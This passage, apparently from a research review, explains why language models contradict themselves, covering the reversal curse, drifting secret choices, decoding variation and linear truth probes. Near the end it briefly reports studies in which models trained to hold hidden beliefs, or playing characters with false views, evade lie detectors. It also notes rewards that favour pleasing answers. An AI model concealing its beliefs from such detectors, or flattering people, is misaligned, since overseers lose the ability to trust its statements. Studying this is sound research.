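Training can still produce agreement as a by-product, because the model uses the same weights to learn from every document. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, trained small models from scratch on text about invented families and then had them complete sentences such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of", with names that had not appeared in training. With 10,000 training samples, accuracy was 95% when the text used ten different arrangements of wording, but 13.5% when it used only one. So next-token prediction can teach a logical relation, but only if the text shows it often and in enough forms.

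Real training text also contains contradictions. Suppose people answer "yes" to "Is this additive safe?" 60% of the time and "yes" to "Is this additive unsafe?" 55% of the time, because different people discuss the two questions in different places. If a share *s* of the answers to a question are "yes" and the model gives "yes" a probability *p*, the expected loss is −*s* log *p* − (1 − *s*) log(1 − *p*), which is lowest at *p* = *s*. A model that fits the text perfectly therefore gives "yes" probabilities of 0.60 and 0.55, and greedy decoding returns "yes" to both questions. More training on the same text would not help. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) points out that models learn to predict what people would write, whether or not it is true.

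Disagreement in the training text can explain contradictions about disputed subjects. It doesn't explain the albatross answers well, since hardly anyone writes that an albatross is not an organism, and it doesn't explain errors about premises in the prompt. In both cases, the missing term explains why training did not remove the contradiction, but not what produced it.

### Facts learned in one direction

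The best-studied consequence of the objective is the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" may be unable to produce A when given B. Berglund and colleagues demonstrated it by fine-tuning GPT-3 (training it further) on invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name came first in 30 facts, the description came first in another 30, and a third 30 appeared in both orders to help the model learn that such statements can be reversed. Each fact came in 30 paraphrases.

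| Order in training | Accuracy when the question keeps the order | Accuracy when the question reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When given a description, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the data. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

A second experiment used real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given those parents and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when given her name. This evidence is weaker because outsiders don't know in which order GPT-4's training data stated these facts, and OpenAI may have trained the model to withhold information about private individuals. But Llama-1 models without such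 post-training showed the same imbalance.

One possible reason is that a document that reads "A is B" adds a term to the training loss for *p*(B | A is), but no term for the probability of A given B. Berglund and colleagues propose that each update stores information about B with A but need not store information about A with B. They only sketched this explanation, but later experiments have supported it.

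A model learns to produce A from B only if training makes it predict A from B. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested this most directly in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, using training methods that hide some of the words in a sentence and make the model fill them in. When the hidden words sometimes included A, the models correctly answered between 17% and 100% of the reversed questions, which give B and ask for A, depending on the method and the data. When the hidden words never included A, accuracy was 0% on all three datasets. Even the successful models seemed to store the two directions separately, since a fact and its reverse were no more closely linked internally than other pairs of facts. The test for these links could detect only linear ones, so a nonlinear link remains possible.

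Zhu and colleagues ruled out a different explanation, that models don't understand inverse relations. After training on "A is the father of B", their models could answer "Who is the son of A?", with accuracy peaking above 95%. This question requires the inverse relation but keeps A before B. Performance dropped sharply when the question reversed the order of the names. Training on both orders reduced this drop, and diffusion models, which don't generate text from left to right, did not show it.

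Changes to training can reduce the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, reached about 80% accuracy on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues greatly improved performance on reversal tasks by training models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) describes a remedy that changes only the training data. Ordinary next-token prediction allows a model to learn the reverse direction but does not require it to.

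The effect is now much smaller in large models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, asked 13 models about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when the question reversed it. Extended reasoning narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2. One likely reason for the improvement since 2023 is that common facts appear on the web in both orders. Golovneva and colleagues argue that rare facts remain a problem even with trillions of words of training text, because a few topics account for most mentions.

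All 13 models did about as well or better on reversed questions when the question was multiple-choice. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and merely fail to recall it in one, but this does not follow, because a model can use the options to answer from the direction it learned. For example, if the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and "Oasis" is an option, the model can check the learned association from Oasis to the club without having to get from the club to the band.

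A model that fails a reversal contradicts itself only if its second answer rules out the first. If it names Tom Cruise's mother and then answers "I don't know" when asked for her son, it is unhelpful but consistent, but denying that she has a son would contradict its first answer. For a failed reversal to count as a contradiction, the reverse question must also have one right answer. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping A and B does not always produce a valid inverse.

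The reversal curse thus explains some conflicts between answers to "who" and "what" questions, mainly about obscure facts. It explains little about yes-or-no questions that mention both items, like those about the albatross or which of two cities lies further east. It also doesn't explain the failures on CRTBench, where most questions supply their premises, since Berglund and colleagues found that models have no trouble reversing a statement that is in the prompt.

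### Choices that the model never wrote down

If someone asks a model to think of a number without revealing it, no number appears in the visible conversation, and a standard chat has no other way to carry a choice over to the next turn. Even when a model reasons at length before replying, chat systems usually discard that reasoning between turns.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, studied the effect with a version of twenty questions. A model received ten numbers or ten named things and had to choose one secretly. A second model tried to identify it with yes-or-no questions. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy only, asked the first model which item it had chosen. The drift rate is the number of times the reported item changed, divided by the number of turns. The researchers also had another model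 judge whether the yes-or-no answers contradicted each other.

| Model | Drift rate, numbers | Dialogues with a contradiction, numbers | Drift rate, things | Dialogues with a contradiction, things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 43% | 11% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6, reasoning | 29% | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 81% | 38% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 54% | 29% | 27% | 7% |
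| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 12% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 71% | 0% | 33% | 2% |

The answering models ran at temperature 0, except for some reasoning versions that did not allow it, so random sampling cannot explain most of the drift. Nearly every dialogue contained at least one change. The exact rates are uncertain because, judging by the percentages, each model had only about 20 to 40 dialogues, and many of those shared their opening turns.

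A model's secret can drift without causing a contradiction, as long as at least one item on the list fits all its answers. If the secret changes from a polar bear to a panda and every answer so far is true of both, the visible conversation stays consistent. GPT-4o's reported item changed in every dialogue, yet the judge found no contradictions in its answers.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, offer a proof that a model with access only to the visible conversation cannot reliably keep its answers consistent with a secret it has chosen. Suppose the conversation so far fits two secrets, *s* and *s*′, and the next question has a different correct answer for each. The model's reply depends only on the conversation and the question, so it has the same probabilities whether the secret is *s* or *s*′, and it cannot be reliably right for both. The proof applies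 only when the model makes the choice afresh, so that the secret could have been either one. It does not cover a model whose weights always lead it to the same secret, because that model could work out the secret again at every turn.

Their experiment isolates the cause well because it tests the same models with and without private notes. Four open-weight models played hangman and a second game in which they acted as a patient with a hidden illness. After four turns, the researchers asked each model to reveal its secret and, in separate copies of the conversation, asked whether each of five candidates was the secret. A model passed if it said yes only to the secret it had revealed. The models passed 2% to 12% of the hangman games without notes and 76% to 100% with notes that the system updated after every turn. In the illness game, they passed 2% to 26% without notes and 18% to 96% with them.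 The model that passed only 18% with notes strongly tended to reveal the illness too early.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested whether models pick a number when told to think of one, without asking them to reveal it. In each conversation, they told a model to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked whether it was one particular number. They repeated this 200 times for each number. If the model really picks a number before the question, the ten probabilities of "yes" must add up to 1, even if it picks a different number each time. Seven of the 17 models always said "no", so their sum was 0. A few models had sums close to 1, but mostly because they said "yes" to 7. One of these, a version of GPT-4o, had a sum of 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3.

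The same paper also shows that this explanation is incomplete. In a longer game, GPT-4o answered up to 250 questions comparing its secret object with others, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. It answered all 250 without contradicting itself in 13.5% of games. This rose to only 27.5% when the researchers restated the object at every turn and supplied the correct rankings. Huang and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the lack of a hidden choice, but almost three quarters of games still failed when the model didn't have to remember its object. Most of those failures must come from errors in the comparisons or from the distraction of a long conversation.

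A missing record can therefore explain why a model changes a secret, a plan or an invented detail that it never stated, but not why it contradicts itself about whether an albatross is an organism. The answer to that question does not depend on an earlier choice.

### A test of the missing term

Luo and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the loss itself. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-14B on 1,009 number-guessing dialogues that contained no contradictions. One version used the ordinary next-token loss on the model's reports of its secret. Another used a term that ties each report to the first one:

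*D*(*P*ₜ ‖ *P*₁) = Σᵢ *P*ₜ(*i*) log [*P*ₜ(*i*) / *P*₁(*i*)]

*P*ₜ(*i*) is the probability that the model names item *i* at turn *t*. The term, known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical.

| Training | Drift rate | Dialogues with any drift | KL divergence between successive turns | Dialogues with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 100% | 3.30 | 100% |
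| Ordinary loss | 32% | 76% | 0.47 | 14% |
| Tying term | 14% | 95% | 1.41 | 100% |
| Both | 14% | 95% | 1.46 | 95% |

The paper concludes that the tying term makes the model's choice more persistent and that the ordinary loss does not. The drift rate supports this, but the ordinary loss did better on the other three measures and removed most of the contradictions. The tying term removed none, perhaps because it ties together the model's reports of the secret but not its yes-or-no answers. For one model and one game, the experiment shows that a loss can stabilize the outputs it ties together. It also suggests that ordinary training on consistent text can reduce contradictions, but it does not show that they come from the lack of a tying term.

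### Variation from decoding

Sampling can make a model contradict itself on a single question. Suppose a model at temperature 1 answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1. Two independent runs then disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. With the same weights and question, the odds of "yes" at temperature τ are 9^(1/τ) to 1. At τ = 0.5 the odds are 81 to 1 and the runs disagree 2.4% of the time, while at τ = 2 the odds are 3 to 1 and they disagree 37.5% of the time.

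Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, measured how well correct answers withstand higher temperatures. For each of five models and three datasets, they selected 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly at temperature 0. They then raised the temperature in steps of 0.2 up to 2.0, with ten runs per step. The breaking temperature *t* is the first at which fewer than half of the runs are correct. Their Factual Robustness Score combines it with the entropy *H* of the original answer, a measure of uncertainty that runs from 0 to 1 here:

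*f* = (1 − *H*)ᵈ(*t* + 1) − *H*/(*t* + 1)

score = (*f* + 1)/(*f* + 2)

A larger exponent *d* penalizes uncertainty more heavily. With *d* = 1, average scores ranged from 0.76 for LLaMA-3.2-3B to 0.94 for Qwen-2.5-14B. The scale makes weak results look good, because an answer with *H* = 0.3 that breaks at a temperature of 0.2, the lowest tested, still scores 0.61. Accuracy is easier to interpret. It fell for every model as the temperature rose, and the smaller LLaMA models lost more than 60% of their accuracy in some cases. Numerical answers were the most robust and names of people the least, possibly because names are longer and give the model more chances to pick a wrong token.

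The study isolates the effect of sampling by varying only the temperature. It covers only answers that start out correct, so it does not measure how often sampling turns a wrong answer into a right one.

Some variation remains at temperature 0, even though the system draws no random numbers, because computers round the results of arithmetic. With rounding, a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In the 16-bit format BF16, for example, the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 depends on whether the computer adds the two small numbers first. Following work at Thinking Machines Lab, *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the arithmetic. The same prompt can then produce slightly different scores for each token. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), these differences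 can change the chosen token when the top two scores are almost equal.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen3-8B received the same prompt alone and in four kinds of batch, always with greedy decoding. Three batches gave the same output as the prompt alone, but the fourth diverged at token 58. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. In BF16, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. The variation disappeared in the more precise 32-bit format. For the two models that did not reason at length, the standard deviation was below 2 points even in BF16, because a small early difference has less opportunity to grow in a shorter answer.

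Neither kind of variation can explain most of the contradictions on CRTBench. GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict far more often after a contrapositive than after a "passive" rewording, whereas chance variation would affect both about equally, unless the contrapositives had left the model almost undecided. To separate chance from the effect of wording, a tester can ask exactly the same question several times and see how often the answer changes.

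### Rewards for single answers

In post-training by reinforcement learning, the model generates an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, and the system gives it a reward *r*(*x*, *y*). Training then raises the average reward:

*J* = average of *r*(*x*, *y*) over prompts and sampled answers

As in pretraining, each term in the training objective covers one answer. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes reward schemes that favor answers that are both correct and short. It also cites a model that answered "yes" when asked whether the film *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, and "yes" again when the question swapped the two films. A reward based on a single answer does not penalize the contradiction between them.

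The effect depends on what the reward measures. If it measures truth, it discourages contradictions indirectly, because two true answers cannot contradict each other. In the example, one of the two answers would lose its reward if training included that question. If the reward measures whether a person likes the answer, "yes" to both questions could earn the full reward, since each answer may look plausible on its own. Rewards for single answers should therefore contribute most to contradictions where nobody can easily check the truth, or where people prefer answers that agree with them. Some of these rewards also encourage guessing, which matters for hallucination.

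The evidence for this cause is the weakest. Yang and colleagues found that open reasoning models became less consistent when prompted to skip their reasoning or keep it short. This fits the gains from high reasoning effort on CRTBench, and it suggests that rewarding brevity in training could make models less consistent. But the researchers changed the instructions, not the rewards, so the result does not isolate the effect of training. The strong performance of o4-mini, a reasoning model, also counts against any simple claim that reinforcement learning makes models inconsistent. Researchers could isolate the cause by training two copies of a model on the same questions, rewarding one copy for each answer separately and the other for sets of answers that agree and are correct.

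## Do models represent truth internally in a way that respects logic?

Training doesn't force a model's answers to be consistent with each other, but a model could represent internally whether a statement is true and still answer incorrectly. Researchers using probes have found such a representation for simple facts in many models, but whether this representation is logically consistent depends on the model, the layer and the kind of statement.

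### How a probe works

To train a probe, researchers give a model statements that they have labelled true or false, one at a time, and record its activations at one layer. They usually take the activations at the last token. Each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token can reflect the whole statement. In Llama-3.1-8B this gives a list *h* of 4,096 numbers for each statement. A linear probe, such as the one used by Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, turns the list into a probability:

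*p*(true | *h*) = σ(*w* · (*h* − *μ*)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *μ* is the average of the lists in the training set. Training adjusts the weights *w* until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, and the resulting *w* is the truth direction. Researchers then test the probe on new statements, preferably about a different topic.

The usual score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. With 100 true statements, 100 false ones and no ties, an AUROC of 0.98 means that the true statement scored higher in 9,800 of the 10,000 pairs. An AUROC of 0.5 means the probe ranks true statements against false ones no better than chance. An AUROC near 0 means it separates the two groups almost perfectly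 but gives the false statements the higher scores.

Small details of an experiment can make a probe appear to detect truth. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, ended every statement with a full stop so that true and false statements had the same last token. Without the full stop, the AUROC averaged 0.534 across six models even before the first layer (chance is 0.5), because the final words differed. Picking the best of many layers also inflates the score. When Vicidomini shuffled the labels of 45 pairs of statements, the best layer still averaged 0.588. However, high probe scores also depend on the model's trained weights. When Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers, the AUROC of their four kinds of probe fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

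### Early successes and the failure on negation

Burns and colleagues introduced a method in 2022 that needs no truth labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It takes pairs consisting of a statement *x*⁺ and its negation *x*⁻, and trains a probe *p* to minimize

(1 − *p*(*x*⁺) − *p*(*x*⁻))² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The first term penalizes the probe for contradicting itself, a kind of penalty that pretraining does not apply to the model. The second term prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. CCS often exceeded 80% accuracy and was slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. It did worse on GPT-J (62%), the only model in the study built like today's chat models.

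In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks on labelled statements about six topics, such as animals and chemical elements, using activations from Meta's OPT-6.7b. The probes also did well on a topic they had not seen in training. But the data contained hardly any negations, as Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, pointed out. They rebuilt the probes on LLaMA 30b and tested them on scientific facts and on negated versions of those facts:

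| Layer | Accuracy on facts | Accuracy on negated facts | Accuracy on negated facts after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

The probes still did little better than chance, even though the extra training included the affirmative version of every fact in the test and 550 negated statements about companies.

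CCS also failed in their tests, with accuracy between 50% and 57%. In the last layer, the probes' average output was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones. They had learned to detect the word "not". Such a probe carries no information about truth, but it satisfies the CCS objective almost perfectly because its two outputs always add up to about 1 and are never close to each other.

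Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, obtained better results with simpler, less ambiguous statements and the LLaMA-2 models. In the 13B and 70B versions, the internal representations of true and false statements formed visibly separate groups. Probes trained only on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", classified statements about Spanish vocabulary as true or false with over 95% accuracy. Training on statements together with their opposites generally helped the probes work on other kinds of statement.

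Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes were only detecting probable text. For affirmative statements about cities, truth correlated strongly with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text (*r* = 0.85). For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because the model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in". Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some of the negated sets, so the models must represent something about truth beyond how probable a sentence is.

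### Why "Paris is not in France" reverses a probe

A probe might detect only whether a statement pairs two things that belong together, like Paris and France, which is the kind of feature Marks and Tegmark call "close association". The variable *τ* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one.

| Statement | Truth *τ* | Polarity *p* | Association *τp* |
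|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The probe has an AUROC of 1 on the affirmative rows, where association and truth are identical, and 0 on the negated rows, where they are opposites. Affirmative data alone, in any amount, could not distinguish the two.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that models represent both quantities. They approximate the activations for a statement about a given topic as

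*h* ≈ *μ* + *τ* *t*_G + *τp* *t*_P

Here *μ* is the average for the topic, *t*_G is a general truth direction, and *t*_P is a "polarity-sensitive" direction that flips with negation. *τp* is the association column of the table, so *t*_P behaves as an association detector would. In LLaMA3-8B, *t*_G separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, with an AUROC of 0.98. The AUROC along *t*_P was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. Bürger and colleagues found similar pairs of directions in Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA-2 models.

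The formula shows when a probe fails. Its score for a statement is

*w* · (*h* − *μ*) ≈ *τ*(*w* · *t*_G + *p* *w* · *t*_P)

If the probe is trained only on affirmative statements and *w* is the average true statement minus the average false one, *w* points along *t*_G + *t*_P. The score for a negated statement is then proportional to *τ*(|*t*_G|² − |*t*_P|²). On negated statements, the probe therefore works if *t*_G is longer than *t*_P, swaps true and false if *t*_P is longer, and does no better than chance if they are equally long.

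Vicidomini's measurements on the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B fit this account. The affirmative and negated truth directions had a cosine of −0.415, so they pointed partly in opposite directions and *t*_P was longer than the general direction. A direction fitted to affirmative statements scored 0.981 on affirmative facts but only 0.079 on negated ones, where the general direction scored 0.954.

### How the signal changes with depth and difficulty

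Bürger and colleagues examined a single layer of each model. Poulis and colleagues (April 2026) trained a probe at every layer of four instruction-tuned models, two from the Llama family (Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B) and two from the Gemma 2 family, with about 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used nine tasks with between 1,000 and 2,000 statements each, half of them true:

| Task | What it takes to judge the statement | Example | Signal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
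|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | Nearly perfect from layer 4 |
| F1 | One fact and a negation | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | Nearly perfect in early to middle layers |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | Nearly perfect in early to middle layers |
| F3 | Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. | Nearly perfect in early to middle layers |
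| F4 | Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | Appears late, AUROC about 0.8 |
| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston. | Appears late, weak |
| A1 | One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | Appears late, then clear |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Appears late, weaker |
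| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | Appears late, weakest |

These results are for probes trained and tested on the same task. A probe trained on F0 and tested on the negations in F1 had an AUROC close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although it was almost perfect on F0 in the same layers. In the middle layers it worked well on both.

The balance between the two directions changes over the same layers. At layer 7, *t*_P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and *t*_G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues used for LLaMA3-8B, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, *t*_G explained more than *t*_P, whose share was falling. A probe trained on affirmative statements should therefore stop reversing true and false on negated statements around layer 12, roughly where the measured AUROC recovers. Marks and Tegmark had already seen this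 shift in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for affirmative and negated city statements were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth in language models. This limits Bürger and colleagues' account but does not refute it, because the general direction they identified is the one that remains. The finding also suggests that a model first represents the association between Paris and France and only later incorporates "not".

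Counting was much harder. A probe trained on F3 had an AUROC of only 0.57 on F4, although one trained on F4 reached 0.82. The signal weakened once the list had three cities. With two cities and a claim that both are in France, a model can check each city separately without counting, which probably explains why F3 looked so easy. In arithmetic, probes trained on one operation did worse on two and worse again on three. Probes trained on two operations still had an AUROC below 0.65 on three. However, a probe trained on single sums averaged 0.96 on F0 to F2 at layer 25, so the signals for correct sums and true facts overlap.

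Poulis and colleagues argue that the failure to transfer from F3 to F4 cannot be due to a lack of ability, because a probe can detect the truth of F4 statements. But an AUROC of 0.82 means the probe misranks about 18% of pairs of true and false statements, and the study did not examine the models' own answers. Models with 2 to 9 billion parameters may be unable to do this counting reliably without writing out steps, and then a probe would have no clear truth signal to find. Harder statements were also longer, and the probes could detect only linear signals at the last token.

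The direction also depends on the prompt. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For F0 to F2, the new truth directions were almost at right angles to the old ones. Adding only the question hardly changed the directions. Combining "Answer:" with an irrelevant opening sentence changed them more, though less than the full prompt did. A probe at "Answer:" may therefore be detecting the reply the model is about to give as well as a judgment of the statement.

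### Differences between models

Bao and colleagues argue that Levinstein and Herrmann attributed a weakness of the models to the probes. Bao's team trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations, using eight models and four kinds of probe. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B and its chat version. They succeeded on four topics with both versions of Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the kind of probe made almost no difference.

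The trend is plausible, but the test is lenient because it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. Bao and colleagues also used only one layer of each model. For the Llama-3.1-8B models it was layer 12 or 13, where Poulis and colleagues found *t*_G and *t*_P about equally strong, and where negations should be hardest for a probe to classify. Probes a few layers later might have avoided some of the failures on those models. Layer choice does not explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, however, since they used the last layers of LLaMA 30b. Their older model and more ambiguous statements are more likely causes.

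Bao and colleagues also tested compound statements on Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on simple affirmative and negated statements beat chance on every topic, for statements joined by "and" as well as those joined by "or". On three topics, the probes did clearly worse with "or" than with "and".

Even excellent AUROCs on each kind of statement don't show that a probe's judgments are logically consistent, because researchers usually calculate the AUROC for each kind separately. For example, a probe might give "Paris is in France" 0.9, "Paris is in Australia" 0.6, "Paris is not in Australia" 0.5 and "Paris is not in France" 0.2. Its AUROC is 1 on both the affirmative pair and the negated pair. But if it counts every score above 0.4 as true, it accepts both "Paris is in Australia" and "Paris is not in Australia". No threshold classifies all four statements correctly. A test of logical coherence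 has to compare the scores of related statements directly.

### Information that is present and information that is used

A successful probe shows that a simple formula can recover the truth from a model's activations, but it does not show that the model uses this information. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but the uncle does not believe them or act on them.

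Probes that read a model's internal representations can help people filter its answers. Bao and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer trivia questions and kept only the answers that a probe classified as true, which raised accuracy from 55.3% to 64.1%. By these figures, the probe removed about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones.

To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers change the activations and see whether the answer changes. Marks and Tegmark showed LLaMA-2 statements about Spanish words and had it label them "TRUE" or "FALSE". They then added a truth direction to the activations of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones. If *D* is the average of *P*(TRUE) − *P*(FALSE), the effect on false statements is

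effect = (*D*_after − *D*_false)/(*D*_true − *D*_false)

An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones. The table has the results for LLaMA-2-13B. "Difference of means" is the direction from the average false statement to the average true one, and logistic regression is the method in the probe formula above.

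| Training data | Method | Effect, false to true | Effect, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The two methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but their effects were very different, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model uses a direction. A direction that only separates likely from unlikely text also had a strong effect (last row), which complicates the interpretation. All the test statements were affirmative, and their truth and text probability were almost perfectly correlated (*r* = 0.95). The experiment therefore shows that the model uses something along these directions,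 but not whether it is truth or association. Repeating it on negated statements would help distinguish the two. Strengthening an association should make the model less likely to accept "Paris is not in France", while strengthening a signal of truth should make it more likely to.

A model can also have a truth direction and still contradict itself. The albatross answers came from LLaMA-2-70B, one of the models in which Marks and Tegmark found a clear signal of truth, although they did not report results for those sentences. Without comparing probe scores and answers on the same pairs of statements, we can't tell whether such a contradiction comes from a bad internal representation or from a later step that fails to use a good one.

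### Should a belief have to be coherent?

Some philosophers and computer scientists would call an internal signal of truth a belief if it plays the right role. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the signal is mostly right where the model should know the answer.
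- Coherence: it respects logic and probability, and does not change when a sentence is rephrased without a change of meaning.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it to produce its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein give several reasons for requiring coherence. Standard theories of rational belief assume it, and a measurement that changes with superficial wording is unreliable. If a signal marked both "seven is larger than two" and its negation as true, we also could not say what the model believes. But people's beliefs are not fully coherent either, sometimes with good reason, as in the preface paradox, so Herrmann and Levinstein ask only for enough coherence to make the idea of belief useful.

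Coherence is also not sufficient to show that a probe detects truth. A probe that detects "most Westerners believe this" could pass many of the same tests as one that detects "this is true", and the CCS probes that detected "not" gave consistent answers to every pair. Combining the requirements helps, since those CCS probes failed on accuracy. But commonly believed statements are mostly true, so a probe that is accurate on simple facts could still be detecting popularity.

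In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four requirements with linear probes. Large models did well on accuracy, and changing the activations along the probes' directions reliably changed behavior. Probes trained on varied data worked across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard take the results as support for attributing beliefs to models under some philosophical theories, such as minimal functionalism, which defines beliefs by the role they play.

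Other tests raise doubts about what the probes detect. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters with false views, such as conspiracy theorists, and tested eight existing probes on 8,916 of their responses. Many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that differed from what they said, and confirmed those beliefs from the models' written reasoning. Detectors that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models told to lie. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

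Another approach infers beliefs from behavior alone. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) attributes a belief to a model only if its answers to related questions agree, and larger models pass this check more often. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, could predict its responses to 16 different prompts about the same case. The prompts asked for probabilities, decisions and bets concerning kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and social science experiments. For a yes-or-no decision, the assumed relation is

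logit *P*(yes) = *a* + *b* logit(*z*), where logit(*x*) = log(*x*/(1 − *x*))

They estimated *z* from some of a model's responses and used it to predict others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked about 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

This standard is looser than logical coherence. Each prompt has its own *a* and *b*, so a model can give an event a 60% chance, reject a bet that would be profitable at 60%, and still be predictable from one number. Wilder argues in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that some standard of rationality is still unavoidable, because sufficiently strange beliefs and preferences could explain any behavior.

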